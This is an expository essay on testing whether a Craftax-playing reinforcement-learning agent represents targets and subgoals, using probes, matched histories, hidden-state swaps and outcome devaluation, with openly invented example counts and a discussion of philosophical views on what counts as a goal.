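Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers who study the insides of networks often claim more than their type of evidence can support. They sort questions by computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels: whether A correlates with B (association), whether changing A changes B (intervention), and whether changing A would have changed B in one particular case (counterfactual). Evidence from one level doesn't support claims at a higher one. In their example, if a researcher can predict from a layer's activations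 whether a language model will refuse a harmful request, refusal is decodable there, but the layer may not compute it. If changing the layer changes how often the model refuses, that supports a claim about the prompts tested, but it doesn't show that the layer is the mechanism behind refusal.

### A graded list of claims

For a crafting agent, the claims run from weak to strong roughly as follows.

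| Claim | Evidence needed | What could still explain it |
|---|---|---|
| The next target is decodable | A probe on the activations beats the most common label in new episodes | The observation shows the same thing |
| It is easier to read than in the input | The same simple probe does worse on the observation | The network describes the scene in a convenient form |
| The activations add information that the present observation lacks | The probe distinguishes moments with identical observations | The agent remembers facts, such as where iron lies |
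| Behaviour depends on it | Changing it redirects the agent more often than a random change does | It stores a turn or a next move, not a target |
| It works as a target | It survives interruptions, leads to the same thing by different routes, and ends when the agent gets there | The agent collects iron for its own sake |
| It works as a subgoal | The agent drops it when it no longer helps with anything later | A trained rule already covers that situation |

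The first three claims are about association, so the probe may have found something that merely accompanies the target. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses probes meant to detect whether a statement is true. These probes did poorly on negated statements, even after training on other negated examples, and had apparently learned a feature that often accompanies truth.

More data doesn't necessarily solve this problem. Joshi and colleagues point out that testing whether sentiment varies independently of topic requires observing one change while the other stays the same. In ordinary Craftax play, the next target can usually be predicted from the inventory, so the researcher has to construct situations in which it can't.

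### Two histories, one screen

A researcher can rule out the present screen as the explanation by giving the agent two different histories that end in the same state. Craftax-Classic suits this test because iron is used only to make the iron pickaxe and the iron sword. When the test starts, the agent has already mined one piece of iron and made the sword. It holds wood, coal and a stone pickaxe, so it needs only a second piece of iron, which earns no reward itself, to make the iron pickaxe.

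1. Take a frozen recurrent agent that has learned to make iron tools. Build 300 maps, each with a room and a tunnel of 12 squares that leads from the room to a fork. Iron lies beyond one branch and a lake beyond the other, with the sides chosen at random. A table and a furnace stand next to the iron.
2. Override the agent's actions so that it walks past both places and back to the room. Save the game and the hidden state.
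3. Play on from there twice, once with the water level at 9 and once with it at 2. The agent should set out for the iron in the first run and for the lake in the second. Stop each run when the agent enters the tunnel.
4. Load one and the same saved game into both runs, with the water level at 5, but let each run keep its own hidden state.
5. Let both runs continue with the same random numbers. At the sixth square of the tunnel, where neither the iron nor the lake is in view, check that the two observations match exactly and save the hidden states.
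6. Record which of the two places the agent reaches first.

The counts in this example are invented. In 210 of the 300 pairs, the agent goes to the iron in the iron run and to the lake in the water run. In 18 pairs it does the opposite, and in 72 it goes to the same place both times. The game and the random numbers are identical within a pair, so only the hidden state can cause a split. If the hidden states differed in ways unrelated to the target, the 228 split pairs would fall about 114 each way, give or take 15. A count of 210 to 18 means that something from the agent's past that is no longer on the screen still affects where it goes. If the agent went to the same place in nearly all 300 pairs, it would be deciding from the present screen, and there would be little point in probing for a stored choice.

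The next step is to compare the probe's outputs in the 210 pairs that split as expected. The two moments in a pair have the same observation but different labels, so any probe on the observation gets exactly one of them right. If a probe on the hidden state, trained on other maps, is right at 357 of the 420 moments (85 per cent), the hidden state contains information about the next target that the observation lacks.

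The next-target probe could still be detecting a memory of where the iron lies. The agent took the same tour before both runs, so it had the same chance to remember both places, and a second probe trained to predict which side the iron is on should do equally well in the iron runs and the water runs. Suppose this second probe is right in about 95 per cent of each, while the next-target probe predicts "iron" in 178 of the iron runs and only 31 of the water runs. The agent then represents the iron's location in both kinds of run but is heading for it in only one. If the next-target probe predicted "iron" about equally often in both, it would be detecting the memory of the iron's location rather than a choice of target.

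The probe might also be detecting the agent's memory of having been thirsty. To test this, the researcher can add a third history in which the agent becomes thirsty, drinks, and then sets out for the iron. If the probe predicts "water" for most of these runs, it is probably detecting that memory.

### Swapping the hidden states

Loading the same game into both runs already shows what happens when the whole hidden state changes. To find out whether the agent uses the pattern that the probe detects, the researcher swaps only that part. Let h₁ be the hidden state in the iron run, h₂ the one in the water run, and ŵ the probe's direction for water, scaled to length 1. The edited state is

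h′ = h₁ + [ŵ · (h₂ − h₁)]ŵ

This sets the iron run's value along the probe's direction to the water run's value and leaves the rest of the hidden state unchanged. The researcher makes the swap at the sixth square, then lets the agent continue playing with new random numbers. The counts below are also invented.

| What the iron run receives | Runs out of 210 in which the agent goes to the lake |
|---|---|
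| Nothing | 12 |
| A random change of the same size | 15 |
| The probe's component from a water run on the same map | 141 |
| The probe's component from a water run on a mirrored map | 133 |
| The whole hidden state from a water run on the same map | 195 |

The 141 changed routes, compared with 15 for a random change, would show that the agent uses this component. If only 20 routes changed, the last row would still show that the hidden state matters, but the agent would be using a different part of it from the one the probe detects.

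The mirrored map tests whether the component represents the lake or a turn. The lake is on the opposite side from where it is on the agent's own map, so a stored "turn left" would send the agent to its own iron, and the number of runs ending at the lake would stay near 12. Because 133 runs ended there, the component seems to represent the lake itself, wherever it is.

Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims about language models largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. In Craftax, some similar claims about an agent are easy to check because the game runs in a simulator. The researcher can restart a saved game with the original random numbers, change only the agent's hidden state, and see whether the agent goes to the lake.

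The same setup can test whether the agent keeps its target after an interruption. Suppose a zombie enters the tunnel, fights the agent for ten steps and disappears. An agent that then chose again based only on the screen would go to the iron as often in the water runs as in the iron runs. An agent that had kept its target would mostly continue to the iron in the iron runs and to the lake in the water runs. To test whether the target ends once the agent reaches it, the researcher can put two pieces of iron side by side when the agent needs only one. If the agent takes one and turns to the furnace, and the probe stops predicting "iron" at that step, the target has ended. An agent that simply responds to visible iron would probably take both.

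### Taking away the use of the iron

None of this shows that the agent gets the iron in order to make the pickaxe. Psychologists test this kind of question with outcome devaluation. In the standard experiment, as *Predictive representations* (2024) describes it, a rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then lets the rat eat its fill and watches whether it still presses the lever when pressing delivers no food. A rat that was pressing to get the food should stop, while one that was pressing out of habit should continue. According to *Navigation through the complex world* (2023), extensively trained animals often continue.

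Proximal policy optimisation is a model-free method, so the agent learns without a model of what its actions lead to. Neuroscientists often associate this kind of learning with habits, and planning with goal-directed behaviour, but *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) notes that researchers have more recently questioned whether habits and model-free learning are the same thing. We therefore can't predict from the training algorithm alone how an agent would behave in a devaluation test.

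The simplest version of this test in Craftax is to give the agent an iron pickaxe when it is halfway through the tunnel. Because the agent already has an iron sword, it then no longer needs the iron for either tool. The researcher also needs a control, such as giving the agent an extra stone, that changes the inventory but leaves the need for iron in place.

| Gift | Iron runs (of 210) in which the agent still mines iron | Water runs (of 210) in which it still reaches the lake |
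|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 198 | 195 |
| One stone | 194 | 193 |
| Iron pickaxe | 37 | 190 |

Once it has the pickaxe, the agent stops seeking iron but still seeks water, so its search for iron depends on whether it has the pickaxe. If both columns had fallen, the pickaxe might have led the agent to pursue something else, such as a diamond, or disrupted its play. If the agent had still mined iron in 190 runs, it might have been collecting iron out of habit or for its own sake.

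Both results have another explanation. The agent has trained for a long time with an iron pickaxe in its inventory, so it may have learned a rule like "if there is no iron pickaxe, go to the iron", which would produce the same drop to 37 without any subgoal. Craftax rewards making a pickaxe, not owning one, so an agent that carries on may still be pursuing that reward if it remembers that it has never made one.

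*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) describes a devaluation test for machines that avoids some of this ambiguity. The researcher sets the outcome's reward to zero in a separate phase and then tests the agent without feedback, so that it learns nothing from the test. In Craftax, the agent would start this phase beside the table and furnace with all the materials in its inventory. One copy of the agent would get no reward for making the pickaxe, and an identical copy would get the usual reward. Both would keep learning during this phase, but neither would search for iron. The researcher would then freeze both copies and put them back in the maps with the tunnel.

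Suppose, again with invented counts, that the unrewarded copy goes for iron in 96 of 300 maps and the rewarded copy in 231, while both go to the lake equally often when thirsty. The search would have become less common even though the agent never practised searching without reward, which would be much better evidence that the search depends on what the pickaxe is worth. The water trips matter because the extra training might have damaged the agent's play in general, and Schulz and Scheuber recommend checking unrelated abilities for this reason. They also suggest comparing a briefly trained copy with one trained at length. If only the second still searches as often after the devaluation, its search has probably become a habit.

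Schulz and Scheuber warn that behaviour in a devaluation task does very little to narrow down the explanation, because agents can solve simple tasks in many ways. They put more weight on interventions inside the network, such as silencing a direct pathway from cue to response, if the researcher can find a separate one. The equivalent here would be to repeat the hidden-state swap in the unrewarded copy. If the iron component no longer affected the copy's behaviour but the water component still did, the iron component's effect would depend on the pickaxe's value.

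### Agents without memory

An agent without memory cannot pass the matched-observation test, because identical screens give it identical activations. With the same random numbers, it would go to the same place both times in each of the 300 pairs. Such an agent cannot store a target, but it could still compute one from each new screen.

The game state can also contain information that an agent would otherwise have to remember. Craftax shows which way the player is facing, so an agent without memory can keep walking west because it already faces west, and appear to be sticking to a destination. The test controls for this by using the same saved game for both runs, including the direction the agent faces.

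Whether a recomputed target counts as a goal depends on the definition. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) require a goal to be an internal state that the agent commits to before acting, that it can carry out by different means in different surroundings, and that persists while it guides the action. They point out that philosophers and cognitive scientists disagree about the last condition. Some say an intention resists reconsideration and stays active until the agent achieves it. On that account, a memoryless Craftax agent's target is not a goal, because the agent recomputes it at every step and a different screen might produce a different target. Others require only that the network explicitly represent the target whenever it causes behaviour, and a memoryless agent could meet that condition.

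An agent that collected iron for its own sake could satisfy all three conditions, because none of them requires the goal to serve a further purpose. Showing that the goal is a subgoal therefore also requires the devaluation test.

### What counts as having a goal

The case for requiring an explicit representation of a subgoal is that it explains what very different actions have in common. An agent may reach the same iron by walking round a lake, building a bridge or digging a tunnel. If one internal state leads to all three, that state also explains why the agent might find a fourth way when those are blocked. It can also explain mistakes, such as when an agent digs towards a square from which someone has removed the iron, acting sensibly on an outdated representation.

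Chalmers (2025) explains in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* why probes alone are poor evidence that an agent holds a subgoal. Theories of what an internal state represents usually appeal to the information it carries, to how the system uses it, or to both. Probes measure information, but goals depend heavily on use, since a system desires an outcome roughly when it acts in ways that would bring that outcome about if its beliefs were true. Training a probe for a goal also requires independent knowledge of what the goal is. Next-target labels don't provide this, because they come from the behaviour that the goal is supposed to explain.

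Others look for goals in the weights, as tendencies that certain situations trigger. Chalmers gives a reason to look there. A person believes that Paris is the capital of France even while asleep, and such inactive beliefs and desires would correspond to a network's weights, and active ones to its activations. A Craftax agent could therefore have a standing goal of getting iron while it is drinking, and a probe on its activations would not detect it. Bush changed what the agent pursued by transplanting a few thousand weights, which is consistent with this view. If an agent's tendencies lead it to iron from almost any starting point and stop once it has made the pickaxe, it is hard to say what an explicit representation of the goal would add.

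But a reactive policy also consists of tendencies that situations trigger. If these tendencies count as goals, then a reactive policy can have goals, and the question becomes how flexible they are. The devaluation test helps answer this, because a fixed trigger and a tendency that depends on the pickaxe's value would produce different results.

A third view judges goals by behaviour alone. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps explain and predict what it does. If "it is getting iron for a pickaxe" correctly predicts the agent's behaviour in thousands of new worlds, including the moment it gives up the search, a probe seems to add little. Much of the matched-observation test fits this view, since the split of 210 to 18 pairs comes from watching where the agent goes.

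However, behaviour alone is consistent with too many goals. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees and could be said to have the goal of doing so. The paper also cites a result from research on inferring rewards from behaviour, which is that a reward that is always zero is consistent with anything an agent does. Experiments that change the agent's situation rule out some candidate goals, so we learn more from devaluation than from a recording of ordinary play.

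Goals may also depend on the agent's surroundings. Suppose a network has learned to seek squares with orange dots, and in its training world every such square is iron. "Get iron" then describes its goal only because orange dots mark iron in that world. In a version of the game where they marked a worthless rock, the same activations would lead the agent to the rock. Chalmers responds by describing the part of the content that depends only on the agent's internal state, which here is something like "the orange-dotted squares around here". That works for a target, but iron is a *subgoal* partly because the game's recipe for a pickaxe requires it, and that recipe isn't inside the agent.

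### Whether anyone can measure goal-directedness

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) make the most direct challenge to the whole project in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. They argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because a measurement shows only how well a chosen model of the agent fits it.

Rajcic and Søgaard first criticise a behavioural measure by MacDermott and colleagues, which scores an agent by how well its actions match the hypothesis that it is optimising a given goal. In a maze with no cheese, every route is equally good for getting cheese, so a mouse that wanders at random is pursuing cheese as well as possible. The measure assigns a score of zero in such cases, but Rajcic and Søgaard object that this doesn't show that the mouse lacks the goal. They also ask how anyone could tell whether a mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just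 to stop being hungry. If a second mouse competes for the cheese, each has to guess what the other will do, and the calculation quickly becomes too large to carry out.

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside the agent doesn't solve the problem, because different networks can implement the same goal in completely different ways. To illustrate this, they trained up to 1,000 small classifiers, each on one of two artificial tasks. Both tasks involved separating two clouds of points, but the clouds were in different places in each task. They then trained linear and nonlinear probes to tell from a classifier's raw weights which task it had learned, and both kinds did no better than chance. They conclude that networks don't directly encode goals and that most pairs of goals can't be told apart by looking inside the network.

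That conclusion is much too broad for the experiment. The networks were classifiers that sorted points, not agents pursuing goals. The probes read weights, whereas those used in Crafter, Craftax and Sokoban read activations. Two networks that compute the same function can also have very different lists of weights, because reordering hidden units along with their connections doesn't change what a network does. A probe trained on at most 1,000 such lists could easily fail even if every network clearly represented its task. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the failure might reflect the limits of their probes, but discount this because both kinds of probe failed. The experiment does support the narrower warning that a probe trained on one agent may not work on another.

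One biological study they cite is more relevant to crafting games. In it, mice appeared to represent their progress through a task rather than the goal itself. A Craftax agent could similarly track how far along the tool chain it is. A probe would then predict the next item well, and giving the agent a pickaxe would move it to the next stage, even though nothing in the network represented iron as a means to a pickaxe.

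No point-by-point reply to Rajcic and Søgaard appears to exist as of October 2026. The closest is *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, which cites them on the limits of behavioural tests. The researchers compared the model's moves with a rough map of the grid decoded from its activations. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were good moves on the decoded map. They infer that many failures came from a wrong picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. But a decoded map with random errors would also make some mistakes look sensible, and across the grid sizes the model's moves fitted the real grid slightly better than the decoded one (about 87 per cent compared with 82.5). The study also doesn't address the objection that different networks may implement the same goal differently.

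Abel and colleagues had already reached a position similar to Rajcic and Søgaard's with a different argument. They argue that whether a system has agency depends on choices the observer makes, including where to draw the boundary around the system and what counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal. For example, if the boundary of a Craftax agent encloses only its last layer, a pattern for "iron" in the encoder is part of the agent's input, not its goal. Their argument is philosophical, without a formal proof. Measurement is still worthwhile, because a researcher can state these choices in advance and others can repeat the experiment with the same ones.

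Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful if researchers make their assumptions clear and apply the measures in suitable settings. Researchers can then use experiments to address the question about the mouse and the cheese. While the agent is in the tunnel, a researcher could remove the piece of iron it has seen and place a new piece two squares further on. If the agent takes the new piece, its target was not the original square. If it also heads for a worthless rock with orange dots, its target was not specifically iron.
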